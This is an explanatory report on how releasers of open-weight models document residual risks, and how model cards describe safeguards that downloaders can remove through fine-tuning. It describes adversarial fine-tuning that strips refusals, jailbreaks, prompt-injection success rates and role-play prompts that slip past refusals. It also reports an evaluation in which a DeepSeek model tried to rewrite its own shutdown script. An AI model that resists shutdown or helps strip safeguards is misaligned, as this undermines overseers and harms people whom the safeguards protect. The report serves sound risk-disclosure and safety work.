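# Disclosing remaining risks and removable safeguards in the documentation of open-weight AI models

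## Open-weight models, their safeguards and their documentation

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The releaser is the organisation that publishes the weights, and a deployer is a person or organisation that puts a downloaded model into use. Most releasers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. After publication, the releaser cannot prevent this or recall the model. It can, however, describe in the documents it publishes with the model what safeguards the model has, how easily they can be removed, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the releaser has applied them.

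### What a downloader gets

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They take up about 61 gibibytes on disk, and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has.

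Training happens in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, which for gpt-oss contained trillions of word fragments. The result is a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Most people know this instruction-tuned version as a chatbot. Developers publish one version or both.

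Training can continue after a model is released. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data to suit it to a task or field, and it can make the model safer or less safe, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024). The report came out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the code-hosting company GitHub. One of its examples is Meditron, a Llama model fine-tuned for medicine. Meditron is a derivative, meaning a modified copy of a released model. Merging two models or compressing one also produces a derivative.

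The alternative to downloading a model is using it through the company's own servers, where customers send requests and receive text but never hold the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. At the fifth level, open-weight release, the releaser usually keeps back the training data and training code, so "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models. Downloaders can change the model in any way, but without the data and code they cannot see what went into it. For instance, they have to learn from the documentation, or infer from tests, whether the releaser removed weapons-related text before training.

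With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own premises and keep patient data there, a small research group can study a system it could not afford to train, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language. Advanced downloadable models are also only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

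### Three places to put a safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output. A releaser can build it into the training data, the model's trained behaviour, or separate software around the model, and a downloader's options differ in each case.

Developers can safeguard a model by removing hazardous text from its training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, reusing filters built for the earlier GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such measures uniquely durable because there is no suppressed capability for a downloader to reactivate. A downloader can still add the missing knowledge by training the model on it or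 by connecting the model to a search tool that retrieves it during use.

Filtering also varies in how well it works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can create durable limits when it covers a whole scientific domain, but is much less effective against simple tendencies such as toxic language. It also cites a study by OpenAI researchers that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Documentation that says only that the releaser "filtered the data" therefore omits how well the filtering worked.

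Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so more training can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. Changing a model's weights or internal workings in this way is called tampering. A model's tamper resistance is the effort it takes to make a safeguard fail, which researchers can measure. Tse and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own appointment letters may weaken the model's safeguards without intending to or noticing.

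An external filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. A company that serves a model from its own machines can pass every request through one. Someone who downloads the model gets at best a separate program to install alongside it, and can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such safeguards trivial to disable but still worth releasing, because they protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse and give developers something to build into products. For an ordinary deployer, a filter that was never running is a bigger practical problem than one that someone removes. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that in some contexts developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its hosted models.

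### No recall and no central view

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own machines. Outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month when their paper was written. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

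When a platform deletes its copy of a model, the model becomes harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But anyone who already has the file keeps it and can upload it elsewhere.

The releaser also can't monitor how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this centrally once people run the model on their own hardware. Not every misuser needs technical skill either, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues observe. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image models have become the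 most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Some releasers stage access to a model before publishing its weights, a step they can't reverse. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to wider use through its servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging a release this way gives the releaser time to find and document faults. Once the weights are out, the model's documentation is one of the few things the releaser can still revise, and only on the pages it controls.

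### The documents that travel with a model

The central document is the model card, which states a model's uses, test results, limits and risks. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They were concerned about biased performance, because commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women and buyers had no documentation to warn them. The paper's two examples, a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, had no refusals to remove, so the original template has no section for safeguards that users can remove.

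The model card has a section to warn readers about out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels of food and toys and the disclaimers in electronics datasheets. They acknowledged that a card is only as useful and accurate as the integrity of its creators allows, and they doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards.

Hugging Face later adopted the model card format, and a card there is a text file in the model's repository. Some cards are now much longer than two pages. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss is about thirty pages long and serves as a technical report, the longer paper in which a releaser describes a model's architecture, training and test results for other specialists. OpenAI says it did not call the document a system card, its name for documentation of a model together with the protections around it, because other people will build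 the systems that gpt-oss runs in and decide how to keep them safe. That choice is accurate, but it leaves a gap in the documentation. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that those who integrate a model need to know its risks in the context of their own system, and the releaser of an open-weight model has never seen that system.

Three more documents cover how the model is used. A responsible-use guide gives deployers advice, such as which filters to add and what to test before launch; "downstream use guidance and tooling" is among the fifteen measures that Srikumar and colleagues list. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the releaser prohibits. The licence sets the legal terms on which people may use, change and pass on the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model cards,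 which inform, from policies, which set norms, and licences, which create legal obligations. A policy is binding only if a licence or contract makes it so. Meta writes its policy for Llama into the licence, whereas OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive software licence, with a usage policy alongside.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found model documentation spread over white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts, so a deployer may have to look in all of them. It also noted that the documentation is often not updated when the model changes.

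### Who reads them

Srikumar and colleagues describe the parties between a releaser and the public. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face store models and make them searchable. Adapters fine-tune or compress them. Application developers build them into products, and distribution platforms such as app stores deliver those products to users. Adapters and application developers have the most use for a model card, since they choose the model and decide which safeguards to add. Hosting platforms need it to know what they are hosting. Researchers outside this chain use the documentation to interpret their own test results.

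There is little evidence on how people read model cards, and it is somewhat discouraging. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment that added detailed cards to 42 popular models and found a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests that adopters notice cards, but downloads don't show whether they read the part about risks. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found that the features most closely tied to popularity help practitioners understand what a model is, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. A keyword search found intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant said that some people read all the documentation, and others read it only once they run into a challenge. The second group could learn that a filter is missing only after its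 absence has caused a problem. The same participant thought that people without training in machine learning may not know what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues also intended model cards for people affected by a model, who might use them "to pursue remedies". These people can rarely do so. Srikumar and colleagues place "AI subjects", such as medical patients and people under surveillance, outside the value chain. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot will normally not know that it came from a fine-tuned copy of a downloaded model, and would have to identify that model before they could read its card.

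### Two readings of a disclosure

In the introduction to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

On one reading, candid disclosure gives deployers what they need to act. They can still install a filter, restrict who uses the product, or test again after fine-tuning, but they can only manage risks they know about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law expects the user of an AI system to manage its risks, while the companies further up the supply chain keep what they know about those risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Candid disclosure would repair part of that. On this view, a releaser that kept quiet about removable safeguards would leave a clinic using the model believing that its refusals were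 a fixed property of the product.

The statement can also be read as a disclaimer, which records that the releaser gave warning and leaves responsibility for whatever happens next with others. Research on AI supply chains gives this reading some support. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus in which engineers took responsibility only for the components under their direct control. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that every organisational boundary is an opportunity to pass blame along, and quotes a machine-learning engineer as saying, "I am just using someone else's component." The people harmed are the least likely to have seen the warning, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how they may be sent from one support channel to the next without redress. It also remains legally unclear who should answer for harm from an open-weight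 model that someone else has modified.

Both readings can be true, and the releaser's motives matter less than whether a deployer can use the text. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the releaser tested the model or when its safeguards fail. A clinic cannot act on such a disclaimer. If the card warned that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals, the clinic would have a reason to repeat its refusal tests after every training run, though it would need the staff to run them.

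## What voluntary guidance asks releasers to disclose

A clinic gets a usable warning only if the releaser chooses to write one. Since 2024, non-binding advice on what to write has come from a non-profit, government agencies in the United States, Britain and China, and a safety organisation working with a model developer. The more recent documents acknowledge that downloaders can remove a model's safeguards, and two of them recommend that releasers test for this before publishing the weights. There is much less advice on whether releasers should then publish the results, and for which readers.

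### Dividing the work in 2024

Srikumar and colleagues' report for the Partnership on AI is mainly about who should do what. It divides fifteen measures among model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, since each can do things the others can't. In November 2024, the organisation applied the same principle to advanced open models in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, reasoning that decentralised development and deployment call for shared responsibility.

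The measure closest to disclosure in the first report is the "downstream use guidance and tooling" that releasers are to provide. A releaser could supply a filter and instructions for installing it without stating how easily the model's refusals can be removed. The clinic would then know what to add but might treat the filter as optional.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report, written for the government, compared three approaches: restricting the availability of weights, continuously evaluating available models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights, and described the result in a fact sheet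 as a call for monitoring.

That conclusion makes disclosure more important, though it doesn't require releasers to disclose anything. A government that monitors models and leaves them available needs to know what each one can do after someone removes its safeguards. The releaser is in the best position to find out before the weights are public.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, did write guidance for developers. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) came out as a public draft in July 2024 and as a second draft in January 2025. One of its objectives is transparency about misuse risk. A draft for comment gives releasers less reason to change their practice than a finished standard would.

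### Britain's emphasis on testing

The UK AI Security Institute published a post on safeguards for open-weight models in August 2025, after developers had released several powerful open-weight reasoning models that summer. Its safeguards team sorted the available measures into those built into a model, those released alongside it, and procedures such as staged deployment. The team rated each measure by its own best guess and singled out training data curation, which reduces the risk of a release, and full-access audits, which measure that risk.

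Auditors with full access have the model's weights and can modify it. Testers who can only send prompts and read replies learn how the unmodified model behaves, but not what it will do after tampering. The Institute therefore calls it a crucial step for open-weight releases to evaluate worst-case capability under adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training intended to elicit harmful behaviour.

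The Institute's advice on publication is less demanding and is meant for a different reader. The Institute recommends detailed documentation because it helps researchers put their study of a system in context. It mentions deployers mostly as people who can build a releaser's filters into their products. A researcher could use a table of results from adversarial fine-tuning, but a clinic would need someone to explain what those results mean for a chatbot that answers patients.

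The Institute also offers an example checklist of questions that a developer could use to summarise how it managed the risks of a release. Of all the guidance, this comes closest to a template. Unlike a general call for openness, a checklist lets readers see which questions the releaser left blank.

The post also points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had by then all reported investigating the removal of some harmful content from their pretraining data, but the public did not know the details of their methods, how the companies evaluated them or how well they worked. Downloaders have more reason to want these details than almost any other safety information, because filtering is the safeguard most likely to survive tampering.

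### China's national framework

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes national standards. It released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unreliable safety mechanisms among the risks inherent in AI models, both closed and open. The developer alone designs a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. People may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can deliver a fix to every copy. TC260 treats deliberate tampering with weights as a separate risk, alongside other attacks on models.

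According to Tse and colleagues' summary, TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules on disclosure. Those who publish or share a model should tell downloaders what its risks are, what security duties they have and which uses are prohibited. This is the clearest request in any of the guidance for releasers to address downloaders.

A statement of users' responsibilities both informs them about the model and assigns them duties, the two functions of disclosure that are hardest to separate. A clinic that reads "you are responsible for filtering outputs" learns that the model comes without a working filter. The same sentence makes the clinic responsible for filtering, and the releaser can cite it if something goes wrong.

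The framework is guidance, but it may have more force than that suggests. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese-language interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, and suggests that companies that follow it will earn their customers' trust. The interviewer notes that version 3.0 also lists forbidden conduct in downloading and using open models, so part of the document addresses users such as the clinic as well as the releaser.

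### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed guidance is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It adapts the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many steps in the earlier framework assumed that a developer could restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. For each stage, Tse and colleagues identified the steps that fail once the weights are public and proposed replacements. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the new framework, releases open-weight models, so the guidance applies to its own releases.

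**Setting the threshold.** Tse and colleagues base a release decision on four things: the settings in which people will run the model, the people or failures that could cause harm, the capability that makes the harm possible, and society's ability to withstand and recover from it. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. This is an overall judgement made without a formula. The same model could therefore be unacceptable to release one year and acceptable later, for instance if checks on orders for synthetic DNA had improved.

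The relevant capability of an open-weight model is whatever a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, which may be well above what the model shows on release. Tse and colleagues also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because access controls reduce some of the risk from hosted models.

**The three zones.** The result of the assessment places a model in a green, yellow or red zone.

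A model is in the green zone if its residual risk is broadly acceptable both as released and after modification, including malicious fine-tuning. The releaser can then publish the weights in full, with baseline safety practices, model documentation and some monitoring through feedback channels. A green rating therefore also covers the model with its safeguards removed. Deployers would benefit from seeing the rating, but Tse and colleagues do not ask releasers to publish it.

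In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The releaser can give access to vetted researchers and auditors, limit downloads to approved uses, or offer the model through its own servers while it evaluates whether to release the weights. This zone needed the most rewriting because the earlier framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model was used. A releaser can do none of these for a copy on someone else's computer. The framework's example of the newer measures is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

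A model enters the red zone when it crosses a red line, an unacceptable outcome that the earlier framework defines for areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. The releaser then suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again. If the releaser learns only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues advise a response across the whole ecosystem, because the model cannot be recalled. They do not specify what the releaser should tell people already running the model, who would need a disclosure most urgently.

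Tse and colleagues argue that the residual risk of an open-weight model depends largely on how durable its safeguards are. According to the framework, only the model's safety training still works once the releaser has given up control of access and use. If further training can undo the safety training, the releaser's estimate of the remaining risk has to allow for a model without it. Refusals are one weak point, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few steps of fine-tuning also often undid attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They warn that the tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable a safeguard is.

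This argument overstates the role of safety training, because the effects of filtering the training data also remain after release. A better version of the claim is that residual risk depends on how much of a model's safety comes from missing knowledge and how much from training to refuse. Two models could refuse the same requests equally often but behave very differently once someone tampers with them. A model card that reports only the refusal rate would not show this difference.

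In their framework, Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled interface, and that developers should reflect this in how they report and use the estimates. The framework does not prescribe a format, such as a range or a confidence rating.

Suppose a releaser finds that its model refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous requests. That figure describes what customers will encounter if the model is hosted, but only the unmodified version if it is downloadable. The releaser could follow the advice by publishing the figure beside a result obtained after tampering, along with a list of the kinds of attack it did not try.

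In their framework, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to the model developer's. A releaser could state which of these its test imitated. "Our safeguards failed against a skilled developer with one machine" would be more informative to a deployer than "safeguards may be circumvented".

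Any such statement can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release.

The framework's most specific instruction about model cards concerns the monitoring of a model's internal reasoning, not removable safeguards. Recent models reason at length internally before they answer, and a model could in principle form a harmful intention there while its visible output stays acceptable. Tse and colleagues want cards to disclose whether extended reasoning is switched on, whether the safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. Disclosures about removable safeguards usually lack this kind of detail. The instruction doesn't fit open-weight models well, though, because the deployer decides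 whether any monitor runs.

Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible after a model is modified, and they intend their transparency and oversight measures partly as a way of dealing with that question. EU rules treat a downstream modifier as the provider once its changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because their framework relies on disclosure to help with an unresolved question of blame, the quality of the disclosure matters more. A vague warning would leave the deployer with the risk but no help in managing it.

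The framework applies only to models whose capabilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier. For models well below it, Tse and colleagues consider simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry to be enough. They cite evidence that the safety gap, the difference in usable dangerous capability with and without safeguards, widens as models get larger, which gives some support to this limit. But a small model's refusals can also erode when, for example, a clinic trains it on harmless data, and its deployers need to know that even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

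### Agreement and gaps

The table shows which guidance addresses each of four disclosures, leaving aside NTIA's advice to the government and NIST's drafts.

| Disclosure | Who asks for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses of the safeguards | TC260: inform users of the risks of a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues: let estimates of residual risk reflect their wider uncertainty. | How specific the releaser should be about each safeguard |
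| Results of tampering tests | UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues: evaluate the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning, and publish detailed documentation. | Whether the documentation has to include the tampering results |
| Prohibited uses | TC260: model providers and open-source communities should specify them. | How a prohibition reaches people who get a modified copy |
| What deployers should add | Srikumar and colleagues: provide guidance and tooling. TC260: explain users' security responsibilities. UK AI Security Institute: release filters that developers can build into products. | The minimum protection for a given kind of use |

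There is broad agreement that the releaser cannot manage the risk alone. The British and Chinese documents also agree that safeguards on open-weight models can be removed, and the UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues both conclude that testing only the unmodified model is inadequate. The three differ mainly in whom they want to inform. TC260 focuses on users, the Institute mostly on researchers, and Tse and colleagues on outside reviewers and the developers who make release decisions.

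None of the guidance sets a figure for how much tampering a safeguard should withstand, or a standard way to express it. The Institute writes that people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of examples, and releasers could describe their own safeguards in the same terms in a model card. There is also no agreed place for the warning, so a releaser could put it on page 25 of a technical report and still have disclosed it.

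### Do releasers follow the guidance?

There is little evidence that the guidance has changed what releasers do, partly because some of the best practice predates it. OpenAI published a study of its own malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, more than three weeks before the UK AI Security Institute's post. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, three months before the framework it helped to write. In both cases the guidance described what a releaser had already done, though that can still be useful to other releasers.

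DeepSeek is a better test because it adopted its policy after most of the guidance had appeared. It published a summary of its risk management policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. The policy also separates approval for hosting a model from approval for releasing its weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, though DeepSeek may not have taken the idea from them.

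DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models in each of the four areas. A model weaker than the best downloadable model in an area can go through the standard procedure. A model that matches or exceeds it needs additional analysis, mitigation and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

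Under its policy, DeepSeek will test a model without the filters that run on its servers before releasing any weights. An evaluation by Concordia AI, published about a week before the policy, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Someone who downloaded the model after reading only the 12% figure would have greatly underestimated how often it does this without those safeguards.

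The result also weakens Tse and colleagues' reason for leaving loss of control out of their list of risks, which was that they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. One result for one model doesn't settle the matter, but it is the kind of evidence they said would lead them to add loss of control.

However, removing server-side filters is a much milder test than tampering, because it leaves the model's own refusals in place. The UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues want to know what happens after someone has trained those refusals away. Neither ChinaTechNews nor 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes such a test in DeepSeek's policy. A model could pass DeepSeek's test and still lose its refusals after a short round of fine-tuning.

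ChinaTechNews reports that the policy requires DeepSeek's future model cards to state the risks that the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so readers may have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's next model cards will be an early indication of whether it keeps its own, especially if it has to explain why it released a model that performed badly without its filters.

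## Describing the safeguards a model ships with

Most deployers learn about a model's safeguards from a few paragraphs in its model card. A reader can check any card for five things: what the model refuses and in which test, which failures the releaser names, whether the releaser discloses that other people can remove the safeguards, what a deployer should do, and which risks are missing.

The documentation for four model families describes their safeguards quite differently: Meta's Llama and its successor, Muse; Google's Gemma; OpenAI's gpt-oss; and Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026.

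### The models now on offer

Meta's newest open-weight models are no longer called Llama. Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's previous model when the company launched Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model with 30 billion weights, that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

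On 15 October Meta published the weights of a far larger model. It has 816 billion weights and fits on two high-end desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Llama 3 and Llama 4 are still on the menu of Meta's developer website, so new deployers may choose them.

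Google released Gemma 4, its current generation of Gemma models, on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026). It comes in five sizes, the smallest of which run on phones. The Decoder reported that it is the first Gemma under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### What the model refuses

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card on the download page of the largest Gemma 4 model, lists five kinds of content that the company's policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for every model size and major improvements over earlier generations, but the card gives no figures for either claim. A developer cannot tell whether "minimal" means one bad answer in a thousand prompts or one in twenty, or how hard the prompts were.

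Google DeepMind states that it tested the models without safety filters, which is how many downloaders will run them, but it is less clear about which version it tested. Gemma 4 comes in base and instruction-tuned versions. This safety section is on the page for a base model, although most of the sample code there loads an instruction-tuned version. The card labels its capability benchmarks as results for the instruction-tuned models but has no such label for the safety results. Someone who downloads the base model could easily assume that the safety results describe it.

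Unsloth, a company that republishes models in compressed form, reproduces Meta's card for Muse Glimmer on its download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Meta describes the model's training to refuse harmful requests as "standard alignment" and gives no refusal rate. Meta did have a refusal rate for the closed Muse Spark, which refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune.

The card has two other safety results. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material the model was working on, and 28.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 25.6% for the largest Gemma 4 and 40.3% for a Qwen model of similar size. In the other, Muse Glimmer violated rules on sharing personal information about twice as often as Gemma. Both results are relevant to a deployer who wants the model to read email, but neither measures how the model responds to dangerous requests.

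Meta also writes that it evaluated "systems composed of Muse Glimmer models and those safeguards", meaning filters on the input and output. A good result in that test therefore applies to the model and filters together. The 2024 card for Llama 3.1 had almost the same sentence but named the filter, Llama Guard 3. Unsloth's copy of the Muse Glimmer card does not identify "those safeguards".

OpenAI describes its tests of gpt-oss in more detail. It sent the models requests for content that its policies disallow and had other language models judge whether the replies were unsafe. Its older set of requests had become too easy to show differences between recent models, so it added a harder set with long, realistic conversations. Both gpt-oss models performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini overall, but the smaller one did worse than o4-mini on requests about illicit or violent activity. OpenAI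 also tested the models against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is the easiest of the four to use for numbers:

- 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a benchmark in which experts wrote requests for help with weapons, terrorism and crime.
- 95.9% on the benign part of FORTRESS, which contains harmless requests on related subjects.
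- 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests that researchers use to study jailbreaks.

The card doesn't explain the scales. Higher appears to be better on all three, so a high adversarial score would mean safe responses to harmful requests, and a high benign score would mean proper answers to harmless ones. A reader needs both FORTRESS figures because a model that refused everything would get a perfect adversarial score. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 96.0% on adversarial requests but only 55.1% on benign ones.

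All nine models in Thinking Machines Lab's table score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so the benchmark hardly separates them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling both score 98.6%, but on adversarial FORTRESS requests DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 36.0% and Inkling 78.0%. If the releaser had published only StrongREJECT scores, a deployer would have thought the two models equally hard to misuse.

Scores from tests with the same name also may not be comparable. For the test it calls StrongReject, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal tests and graded the replies against its own policies. Thinking Machines Lab does not describe its version of StrongReject in the Inkling card, so there is no sound basis for comparing the two companies' scores.

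### What a refusal score covers

Inkling's scores, like any refusal rate, apply only to the model as released, not to modified copies. This limit affects most of the people the company built Inkling for. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes the company's description of the model as "a good open-weights base for customization", and the company runs its own fine-tuning service. The published 78.0% was measured on the original model, not on the versions customers fine-tune there.

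The scores may not apply to every official version. Thinking Machines Lab distributes Inkling in a full format and a compressed one that needs less than a third of the memory, but doesn't specify in the model card which of them went through the safety tests. Meta measured how compression affects Muse Glimmer's accuracy on 15 common benchmarks and found an average loss of 0.2% or 1.0%, depending on the version. Deployers still don't know whether the compressed model refuses as reliably as the original, because Meta's average covers only accuracy.

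A published score is still useful as a baseline. A clinic could run the same test on the downloaded model to check that it gets roughly the published result, fine-tune the model on its appointment letters, and run the test again. If the score falls from 78% to 60%, the clinic knows how much fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. For this, the releaser has to publish the version of the test, the model's settings, any instructions it gave the model beforehand, and how it graded the answers. The repeated test would show how the clinic's copy responds to requests, but not how easily someone could deliberately remove the remaining refusals.

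### The failures that releasers name

The most useful sentence in the Inkling model card describes the model's "occasional tendency to comply with role-play and indirectly framed prompts" on harmful subjects. A developer building a clinic's chatbot with the model then has a reason to test, before launch, whether it will give a dangerous dose when a patient asks it to play a pharmacist in a film. The developer also has a reason to add a filter that checks the model's answers however the request was framed.

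"Occasional" is harder to interpret because Thinking Machines Lab doesn't connect the word to any of its scores. The model fell 22 points short of 100 on the adversarial FORTRESS requests. Experts wrote those requests to be difficult, and ordinary patients will send few like them, so the failure rate in a clinic should be much lower. A reader can't tell whether "occasional" refers to the FORTRESS failures or to rarer ones that the company's testers found in conversation.

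OpenAI discloses a different weakness in its gpt-oss models. Deployers usually control a chatbot through a system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first words. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize the system message over anything the user writes, but found both generally worse at this than o4-mini. OpenAI says developers may therefore be less able to stop jailbreaks by writing rules into the system message. A clinic that had planned to rely on the rule "never discuss dosages" would learn from this that it needs a stronger safeguard. OpenAI adds that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

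OpenAI also warns developers not to show users the models' written reasoning without filtering or summarising it. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning to look acceptable, because that could teach a model to hide bad intentions, so the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI also measured how often the models make things up. On a set of short factual questions without web access, the larger model gave a wrong answer 78% of the time and the smaller one 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. In the same card, OpenAI reports strong results on a test of health conversations, then states that the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The clinic should read the health results together with that statement and the error rates.

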